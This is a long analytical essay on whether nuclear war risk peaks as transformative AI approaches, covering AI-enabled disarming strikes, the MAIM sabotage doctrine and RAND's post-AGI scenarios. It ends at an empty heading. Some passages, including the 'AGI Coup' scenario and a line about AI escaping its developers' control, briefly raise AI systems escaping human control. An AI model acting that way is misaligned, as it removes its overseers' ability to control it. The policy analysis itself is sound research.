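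Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly, Fearon thinks, because of worries about American missile defence. He also asks why a state whose missiles were blocked would not smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, given how much contraband already crosses borders. He suggests it would be remarkable if AI could reliably catch all of those too.

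### Breaking into the command system

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure about cyberattack. The US nuclear command, control and communications network, which detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders, consists of more than 150 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes how the United States is modernising by replacing old analogue equipment with digital technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this shift could give intruders more openings.

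Fearon's main answer is to isolate these systems much more strictly from outside networks and to protect radio orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also notes that disabling communications works only for a time, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its enemy recovered. Winter-Levy agrees that the effect is temporary but thinks a delay could help an attacker still hunting for launchers.

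Some states have also prepared to retaliate without orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if it detected that the leadership was gone. An intruder who cut off communications from the capital therefore could not count on preventing a launch.

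### Limits that apply to any AI

A critic can defeat each of these countermeasures by imagining a more powerful AI. Fearon accepts this and has no reply to the possibility that AI could brainwash a country's generals, though he doubts that nuclear security would then be among the country's five biggest problems. He thinks the debate is useful only if it starts with what no AI could do, and he offers several such limits.

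Physics rules out some inventions altogether. An AI also cannot predict a random decision, such as one a general makes by tossing a coin in a private room. Complex events are unpredictable too when nobody can gather enough information about them, and Fearon compares forecasting a war's course to predicting next week's lottery numbers. Even a brilliant weapon design is useless until people have built factories, trained crews and settled thousands of small disputes over how to use it.

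A disarming strike faces most of these limits at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. An AI might calculate a probability of success, but its owners would have no record of similar attacks to check the figure against. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, from the Arms Control Association, notes that no existing simulation captures how a whole nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis. An attacker would know even less about the system than the defender does.

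Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who examined the problem in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist focuses on sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many instruments into one reliable picture of where the targets are. According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike may be impossible to compute in practice, even with quantum computers, and that defenders can make it harder with decoys. Results of this kind often concern the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation in the case it faced. However, the defender can try to place its decoys so that its own case is a hard one. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist.

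Geist also thinks AI may help hiders more than seekers. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he expects AI to improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". If he is right, better AI on both sides could leave each side less certain where the other's weapons are.

### Why a 95 per cent effective strike is a bad gamble

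Suppose an attacker must destroy 12 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, it has only about a 32% chance of destroying them all. For a 99% chance of complete success, it would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. The outcomes may not be independent, because a single software flaw or good decoy could spoil many of the attacks at once. Such linked failures would make complete success somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests, but more weapons would survive a failed attack.

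A strike that destroys 95% of a rival's weapons also carries a different risk from one that has a 95% chance of destroying them all. Against 300 weapons, the first leaves 15, so the attacker can expect retaliation. *How AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the 80,000 Hours summary, describes this kind of strike and puts the surviving share at 5%, while Winter-Levy uses 10% in the interview itself. The gain from such an attack must outweigh the loss of the cities that the surviving weapons would destroy, whereas the formula for a strike that either works or fails discounts that damage heavily.

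Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, and even a president who did would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads relying on an untested system. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack. He also doubts that a successful strike would bring the control that people expect, since the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority.

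American nuclear policy does not rest entirely on this reasoning. Winter-Levy explains that the US government has long favoured damage limitation, the ability to destroy enough of an enemy's weapons to reduce the harm it could do. Supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Most academic specialists think that pursuing this ability is pointless and destabilising. Leaders who believe in damage limitation probably still would not start a nuclear war in peacetime. But if they thought one was about to start anyway, a strike that destroyed 95% of the enemy's weapons could look much better than waiting.

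### How an AI lead might break deterrence

Goldstein and Salib think deterrence would fail if one nuclear power's AI could disable another's arsenal. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, but they are unsure whether he is right. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks that an intruder could reach, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to attack.

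Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the state building missiles can always overwhelm the state building defences. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, a country with a large AI lead could automate most of the design and administrative work behind military equipment and cut the cost of that equipment about tenfold, while its rival still paid the old prices.

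The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, and others would use light pulses to detect submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken one of the strongest moral restraints on leaders.

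His cost estimate is the weakest part of his argument. He supports it with the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. He expects some of that fall because much of the price of specialised parts pays for design and testing, and military products carry extra paperwork. Even a tenfold cut would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. His example of a leader with a clear advantage uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

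A much richer state might still win a contest at equal prices, and costs could fall further than Pimpale's evidence shows. His argument seriously challenges Fearon's, because many of Fearon's countermeasures assume that a state without AGI can keep up cheaply. Decoys and nets would probably remain cheap, but extra submarines would not. Pimpale says less about testing. His attacker could test each satellite and interceptor, but could not rehearse destroying every submarine, silo and launcher within the same few minutes.

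The projects would also take years to build, and rivals could see many of them under construction. Pimpale expects that, long before the systems worked, states that feared for their deterrents would build more weapons, plan to launch as soon as their sensors reported an attack, and target the chip and AI industries behind the leader's advantage. He adds that sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained AI good enough to sustain its lead. If he is right, the years before a state gained the ability to disarm its rival would be especially tense, as the case for a peak predicts.

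### Does "deterrence will hold" mean "no peak"?

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may disagree with him. Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even when such a strike is impossible. In his chapter of the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that stability depends less on how quickly AGI is approaching, or what it will actually do, than on what leaders expect.

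His warning shows that a war is possible, but not that it is likely. Mueller says war would require AI to give leaders a motive to use force and deterrence to then fail to stop them. He thinks deterrence usually works, especially against major war between great powers, because the consequences are so obvious. A government that fears losing its arsenal in two years still faces a rival whose arsenal works today. He is more worried about small or secret attacks, which look less risky and might escalate.

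Fearon's countermeasures also give frightened leaders an alternative to attacking. The calculation in the previous section offered them only two choices, to attack or to wait. Suppose they can also protect their own arsenal, which cuts the chance of domination by a share h at a cost of C. Using the earlier symbols, they prefer attacking to protecting only when

q × (s − h) × V > e × L − C

With the earlier figures for a strike on data centres, leaders would attack rather than wait once they thought domination was more than 60% likely. If protecting the arsenal cuts that chance by 30% and lowers their payoff by 0.05, attacking is never the better choice, however likely they think domination is. If they think protection would cut the chance by only 10%, they attack once domination seems about 63% likely. In this illustrative example, leaders' decision depends heavily on how effective they think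 protection would be.

Russia's response to American missile defence is an encouraging example. Its leaders apparently feared a shield that was far from able to stop their whole arsenal, but they responded to this exaggerated threat by building new ways to deliver nuclear weapons rather than attacking the United States.

But protecting an arsenal can also raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect worried states to build more warheads, give launch authority to people lower down the chain of command, and cut the number of steps needed to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib discuss systems that would launch automatically unless people kept cancelling, and even a threat to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. All of these measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Michael Horowitz (2026), an editor of the RAND volume, similarly argues that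 the less confidence states have in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to adopt military AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

Fearon accepts much of this. He writes that efforts to restore secure retaliation may bring "dangers and heightened risks", and thinks a planned first strike is less likely than a war that begins because each side in a crisis fears the other will strike first. His argument is therefore consistent with yearly risk rising during the approach to transformative AI. That rise would lead to a peak if states used the time to build safer submarines and better communications, because risk would then fall again. But the danger could last for decades after transformative AI arrived if states had delegated launch authority or installed automatic systems.

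### What leaders would have to understand

Fearon's reasoning would prevent a peak only if leaders accepted that a surviving arsenal protects them even from a much richer and better-armed rival. They would also have to believe that they could keep their arsenal survivable without matching the rival's AI, and that the rival's leaders would never be confident enough to attack it. Fearon himself says the nuclear revolution remains "poorly understood, or neglected", even among defence and foreign policy experts. Winter-Levy sees a similar gap between people who understand AI and people who understand nuclear weapons.

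The second of these beliefs may be the hardest to be confident about. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice if a state covered the ocean with sensors or built a large missile shield, and would have time to respond. But they might not notice if it only used AI to analyse intelligence it already had. A government could then lose the secrecy of its launchers without knowing it, or wrongly fear that it had. Decoys and frequent movement would help in both cases, but the government could not easily tell whether they were enough.

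Leaders who don't know these arguments may still hold back, because they know what nuclear war would be like and have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean. Winter-Levy thinks this difference would make them cautious. It is a strong reason to doubt that many governments would launch a nuclear attack or fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centres. It would restrain secret sabotage less, because leaders may not think sabotage risks nuclear war.

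## The case that threats of sabotage would keep the approach stable

Leaders' greater willingness to use sabotage might help to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can easily cripple one another's AI projects, and that none will risk an open bid for dominance once they all understand this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In the case for a peak, a government that is behind attacks because it fears its rival's AI, whereas under MAIM the government that is ahead foresees that fear and holds back before anyone attacks.

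### Why rivals could disrupt an AI project

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, gave practical reasons why AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage in a September 2025 article in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have such weak security that a well-resourced state can learn what they are doing. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from the race. Hendrycks and colleagues add that burying a data centre would lengthen construction by years, giving rivals time to interfere, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

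They describe an escalation ladder, a series of steps that become more damaging and harder to hide. A worried state begins with espionage, then tries covert sabotage to slow or spoil the rival's project. If that fails, it can mount an open cyberattack, then strike data centres with conventional weapons, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They deny that this is a call to bomb data centres. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says that escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

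Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to arise without any treaty, but they think states would have to work to keep it stable. They propose that each government declare its escalation steps in advance, so that its rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Finally, they recommend inspections, eventually with the help of AI tools, so that a state does not mistake a data centre that runs consumer services for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

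Delaney concludes that a government that wanted MAIM to work should stop short of the strongest cybersecurity for its AI companies, because rivals who can spy on a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less need of missiles. But weaker security could undermine another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory that foreign spies can enter may also be open to other thieves.

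### What MAIM implies for yearly risk

If MAIM works, the approach to transformative AI would be tense, but nuclear risk need not peak then. Governments would spy on one another constantly and some projects would suffer unexplained failures, but no leader would have to choose between war and domination by a rival, because sabotage would always be available as a milder way to stop that rival.

The option of sabotage matters most for a nuclear-armed state that cannot win the race itself. In TIME, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first and would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, a front-runner makes war more likely if it makes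 its projects too hard to sabotage.

They do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, but hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably. That would add years in which governments believe transformative AI is near. If the standoff halved the yearly risk of nuclear war but tripled the length of the approach, the total risk during the approach would rise by about half.

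### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name deliberately echoes MAD, but the two kinds of threat work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's society | To delay or wreck the rival's AI project, then to attack more widely |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What triggers action | A missile launch, which sensors can detect | A judgement that the project has become too dangerous |
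| Likely effect | Near-certain devastation | Uncertain, and perhaps only a delay |
| Repeated use | Effectively once | Many times, with some risk of escalation each time |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to react and traceable to its sender. The victim can still retaliate, and its retaliation would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of these features: an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three.

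Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A front-runner that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This only partly answers the objection, because a government whose training run failed for no clear reason might still blame, and punish, the wrong country.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. MAD succeeds only if no state carries out its threat, but states might carry out MAIM's threat repeatedly. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, ten acts would carry a combined risk of about 18%.

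An anonymous commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends *Superintelligence Strategy* but concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thinks neither was a serious problem while security was terrible and frontier data centres were few, but expects both to need attention eventually.

### Recognising a dangerous project in time

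A state can sabotage the right project at the right moment only if it knows how close its rival is. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could know this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior US policymakers admitted that it had surprised them.

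Misjudging a rival's AI program in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. The opposite mistake would be to miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Each government, knowing that its rival might be misreading it, might also attack first because it expected an attack. Spying could add to the tension, since a state needs much the same access to monitor a project as to steal from it.

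It is also unclear what a state should watch for. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error, because a state that waits for full automation is reacting at the last possible moment. A front-runner could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after its initial training, so foreign spies would struggle even more to predict its abilities.

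Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to interfere. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without stating exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Delaney similarly notes that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down.

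These comparisons are weaker than they look. A state can easily avoid attacking a power grid or flying into foreign airspace, because neither is part of ordinary life. AI companies improve their models every few months for commercial reasons, and they could not tell from a vague warning which improvements to give up. Delaney also argues, more convincingly, that early, limited sabotage can itself show the front-runner what its rival will not tolerate, but the rival would then have to attack to communicate that limit.

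Inspections would help with both problems. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and it could detect violations only if the threat succeeded. He suggests that the only way out may be to threaten the rival's other assets until it admits inspectors, but notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. He would rather set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where monitoring is practical. That would forestall advanced AI, but it would also delay some of its benefits.

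### When sabotage only delays

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the gains. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, and Abecassis doubts that it would be effective enough. Developers track training closely and can return to the last sound version of a model. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but even open attacks never stopped AI development.

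A delay may not deter a government that thinks the prize is world dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, point out that a state that abandons its project loses it, and a state whose rival destroys its project also loses it, so the threat adds little reason to stop. In symbols, let G be the gain from completing the project, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, and K the harm the front-runner expects from attacks and from defending against them. Racing is better than stopping when

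(1 − s) × G > K

If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, K must be at least a fifth of G to deter the front-runner. If leaders think G is enormous, only very reliable sabotage or very severe punishment will deter them. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial towards punishment, which strategists often consider more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, the front-runner has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. If it keeps hardening its project and rejects both negotiation and inspection, its rivals will be more certain that its intentions are hostile and can "justifiably consider sober next steps".

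The reply makes a good case that MAIM would slow a race, but it is less reassuring about war. The "next steps" are the upper part of the escalation ladder, and a rival would reach them just as it became convinced that the front-runner was seeking dominance. Under MAIM, the chance of nuclear war would be highest at that point.

### Whether the threats could cause a war

Rehman and colleagues think MAIM could create the crisis it seeks to prevent. They predict that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack, which gives a front-runner a reason to hurry.

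Wildeford and Delaney have nearly the opposite worry, that nobody would dare to carry out the threat. The 2018 US nuclear posture review, an official policy statement, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague warnings work, but if that threat protects power grids, it may protect data centres too.

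The two objections cannot both fully apply to the same government. Very cautious leaders would not sabotage, so MAIM would neither restrain the race nor start a war. Leaders bold enough to make the threat credible would also be more prone to mistakes. MAIM works only if leaders fall between these extremes, willing to disrupt a dangerous project but to stop well short of war, and trust their rivals to do the same.

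Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for these dangers. They argue that without agreed steps and limits, frightened states would still attack, but with less warning and restraint. They also expect most governments to come to see a bid for AI dominance as a possible act of war and sabotage as self-defence. This would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but it would also weaken one of the inhibitions that now protect data centres from attack.

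Both camps want to reassure frightened governments, but they disagree about how. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI industries, and to hide, disperse and defend their own. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, while Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable. They disagree about whether a well-protected AI project is like a missile submarine. A submarine that survives an attack can only retaliate, whereas an AI project that survives may go on to give its owner a decisive advantage. Protection calms rival states if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, but if a sudden leap is possible, protecting the front-runner frightens everyone else.

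### How likely is the standoff?

Delaney reviewed this debate in December 2025 and reduced the argument to three premises, using China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader.

He gives about 70% to the first, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Chinese spies can follow American progress, and an AI that escaped American control would threaten China too. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so it might surprise Chinese leaders.

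If that premise holds, he puts the probability of the second premise, that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, at about 60%. China might attack because it could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once the United States had a decisive advantage. But it might hold back because it feared escalation or hoped to keep up by copying American models. A war over Taiwan would make attacks on American data centres seem less outlandish.

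He also gives about 60% to the third premise, that the United States would then back down. Its public would rather avoid a world war than win dominance, and China might offer to slow down as well. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, or they might continue AI development at protected sites.

Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development substantially. Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to yield (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), though refusal could mean continuing the race under attack rather than going to war. Together these give a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage, so on these figures most of MAIM's influence would come after an attack. Delaney allows that the United States might not race at all if it foresaw this. His estimates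 are personal judgements, and he treats the US government as a single decision-maker even though private companies make many of the choices.

### A lower peak or a later danger

A rough model shows what MAIM would have to achieve to lower the yearly risk of nuclear war. Let b be the chance that a state bids for dominance in a given year, f the chance that its rival sees a bid when there is none, a the chance that the rival attacks when it sees a bid, and e the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war from such attacks is (b + f) × a × e. The figures below are illustrative.

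| Case | b | f | a | e | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doctrine of sabotage, and rivals rarely attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.30% |
| No doctrine of sabotage, but frightened rivals often attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.20% |
| MAIM deters most bids, without the stabilising measures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60% |
| MAIM deters most bids, with those measures in place | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.14% |
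| The measures are in place, but leaders race anyway | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.62% |

Whether MAIM helps depends largely on what rivals would do without it. RAND's critics assume something like the first row, where bare threats double the risk, while Hendrycks and Khoja assume something like the second, where the same threats halve it. Threats alone can do little about false alarms, because a state wrongly suspected of making a bid has no bid to give up. With declared steps, remote data centres and reliable inspections, MAIM does better than either alternative if it deters most bids.

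Those measures would probably arrive late. Hendrycks and Khoja say states will not rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and they expect deterrence to provide one. The first years of MAIM would then look more like the third row than the fourth, with governments willing to attack but still poorly informed about one another.

MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage. If AI comes to need fewer large data centres, or a front-runner starts building protected sites, the front-runner's rivals will see that they are losing leverage. The commenter who defends *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build a large underground data centre. That would discourage construction, but if the rival built anyway, the state's leaders would have to choose between sabotaging the site before it was finished and losing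 their chance. MAIM is supposed to spare them that choice, and they could face it years before anyone had superintelligence.

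## The case that the greater danger comes during or after arrival

Leaders might not take the threat of domination seriously until superintelligence exists, so they might not face a choice between attacking and being dominated before then. On this view, the risk of nuclear war is highest during or after the arrival of transformative AI, when leaders can see new weapons and a rival's growing power.

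### Why leaders might act late

Governments often fail to plan for trouble they can see coming. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three examples from American policy: the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly failed to prepare for the worst forms those forces might take and had to rework their strategies afterwards. If they treat AI the same way, they will dismiss warnings about superintelligence as speculation during the approach, and the fear that the case for a peak relies on will arise only when the technology arrives.

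States may also have longer to attack than the case for a peak assumes, since that case treats force as useless from arrival onwards. A state with superintelligence would still have to build the sensors, drones or interceptors that could disarm a rival. This might take years, during which the rival's missiles would still work. The rival's leaders would also have much better evidence than before, because they could count satellites and watch weapons tests instead of guessing what was happening inside a data centre.

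However, arrival may have no clear date. At a meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), policymakers and outside experts broadly agreed that the risks would emerge as AI systems improved, rather than depending on a single milestone. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. The same event might therefore alarm some leaders but not others.

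### Eight scenarios for the world after AGI

In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios, which they chose for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They drew on 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. The last column of the table shows what each scenario would mean for the balance between nuclear powers.

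| Scenario | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | The United States builds AGI first, under government control, and rivals fall years behind in using it | One dominant state |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in deploying AGI while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States | One dominant state |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China develop roughly equal AGI | Rivals at similar levels |
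| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it fastest | Several rivals, with one bloc ahead |
| The Wild Frontier | Cheap AGI spreads to many states, companies and other groups | Many rivals, partly outside state control |
| The Corked Bottle | After an AI disaster, states sign a treaty limiting AGI, then cheat | Negotiated balance |
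| The AGI Coup | AI systems cooperate and escape human control | Outside any state's control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears a growing American lead and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan | War before anyone has AGI |

Pavel and colleagues label only one of their scenarios, Mushroom Cloud Computing, as war, and it fits the case that nuclear risk peaks during the approach to transformative AI. But they chose the scenarios for their impact, so the scenarios cannot show which danger is more likely.

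### One dominant state

Once one state's dominance was secure, the yearly risk of nuclear war would probably fall. How far it fell would depend on what the dominant state did about its rivals' nuclear weapons. Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries become too weak to challenge it, but leave open whether they keep their nuclear weapons.

If they do, the result might resemble the real 1990s. Russia kept thousands of warheads after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States did not try to take them by force. The two countries had less to fight over. But Russia's conventional weakness made it rely more on nuclear weapons, and in 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise never to use them first. A nuclear state that had fallen far behind a rival because of AI might do the same. It could still retaliate after an attack, and it would have little reason to start a war unless the dominant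 state threatened something it considered vital.

If the dominant state instead disarms its rivals, by threats or by force, nuclear war between great powers becomes almost impossible because only one of them still has nuclear weapons. Yearly risk would fall further than in any other outcome, but disarming the rivals would probably be extremely dangerous.

The dominance must also last. A RAND report distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage", an early AGI lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. A state with only a head start would face the commitment problem in reverse, because its rivals could not guarantee that they would treat it well once they caught up. Cotton-Barratt adds that if new weapons favoured the attacker, even a state that was clearly ahead might attack a rival to stop it developing them. The American nuclear monopoly was such a head start,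 and the United States did not attack, but it had few bombs then and could not have been sure of winning quickly.

### Between gaining the advantage and using it

The yearly risk of nuclear war might be highest after a state gains the ability to disarm its rivals but before it has used that ability. A rival then still has working weapons but expects to lose them, and perhaps its independence, so it has less to lose from nuclear war than at any earlier time.

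Having little to lose does not by itself give a state a reason to launch. In the earlier formula, leaders attack when q × s × V > e × L. Here q, the chance of domination, is close to 1, but s, the chance that an attack would prevent it, may be tiny. A nuclear launch would also raise e, the chance of nuclear war, to 1. Leaders who understood this might prefer to surrender.

Lagging states might gain more by threatening war than by starting one. They could put their forces on high alert, let commanders launch without further orders, and demand a share of the new technology. The leading state might make a deal rather than accept even a small chance of losing its cities. Fearon describes a crisis as an auction in nuclear risk, which fits this case well because one bidder would believe its survival was at stake.

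The leading state would have its own reason to hurry. Let π be the chance that its strike would destroy all the rival's weapons, and r the chance that the rival will launch if the leading state waits. Suppose that a failed strike and a launch by the rival would do it equal damage. If it cares only about this damage, and not about the people its own strike would kill, it does better to strike when

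r > 1 − π

A state with a 95% chance of a successful strike would attack once it thought its rival was more than 5% likely to launch. With a 70% chance of success, the threshold would be 30%. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect leaders to refuse 95% odds in peacetime, but even those leaders might accept them if they feared a launch, because waiting would also risk nuclear war. The rival could therefore provoke the strike it feared by preparing to launch, even if it meant the preparations only as a warning.

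The danger would be smaller if the rival did not know that the leading state could disarm it, although a leak could then cause a sudden panic. It would also be smaller if the leading state built its new weapons gradually, because the rival could respond to each one and no single moment would be its last chance to act. If takeoff were very fast, the critical period might begin only weeks after the approach ended, so it would hardly matter which of the two was more dangerous. If the weapons took years to build, annual risk could peak long after arrival.

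### Rivals at similar levels

In the Cold War 2 scenario, neither the United States nor China gets far enough ahead to threaten the other's arsenal. Both can still retaliate, and neither expects to be permanently dominated, so the motive for preventive war is weaker than during the approach. However, an accidental clash may become more likely because both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines while tensions persist over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Pavel and colleagues warn that a miscalculation involving these machines could start a war.

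This equality might not last. AI that sped up research would keep producing new weapons, and each might seem about to let one side disarm the other. Leaders would then repeatedly face the same fears as during the approach, and yearly risk might stay high. The risk would depend heavily on whether new weapons helped attackers or defenders more. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, Pavel and colleagues assume that AI's defensive uses keep pace with its offensive ones, so the military balance stays fairly stable. In another scenario, The New '90s, they assume the opposite.

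Kreps is more hopeful, because she expects AGI to help rivals predict how a crisis would unfold. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors think the outcome may depend on whether competition makes openness and shared understanding less likely even after AGI emerges. Rivals could also use AGI to deceive one another, which would offset some of the gains in prediction.

Arrival might also create new disputes. Cotton-Barratt imagines one state opposing anyone having powerful AI while another insists on building it, or states disagreeing about whether people may create AI systems that could suffer. He thinks disputes with no possible compromise rarely cause wars, but these disputes would probably matter much more once the technology existed.

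If AGI became cheap, as in The Wild Frontier, many more states might be able to build advanced weapons. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many other countries would soon build the bomb, though most never did. But if AGI made nuclear weapons easier to build, more pairs of states could fight a nuclear war. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs and fifteen would form 105, though most of these pairs would have no serious quarrel.

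### A negotiated balance

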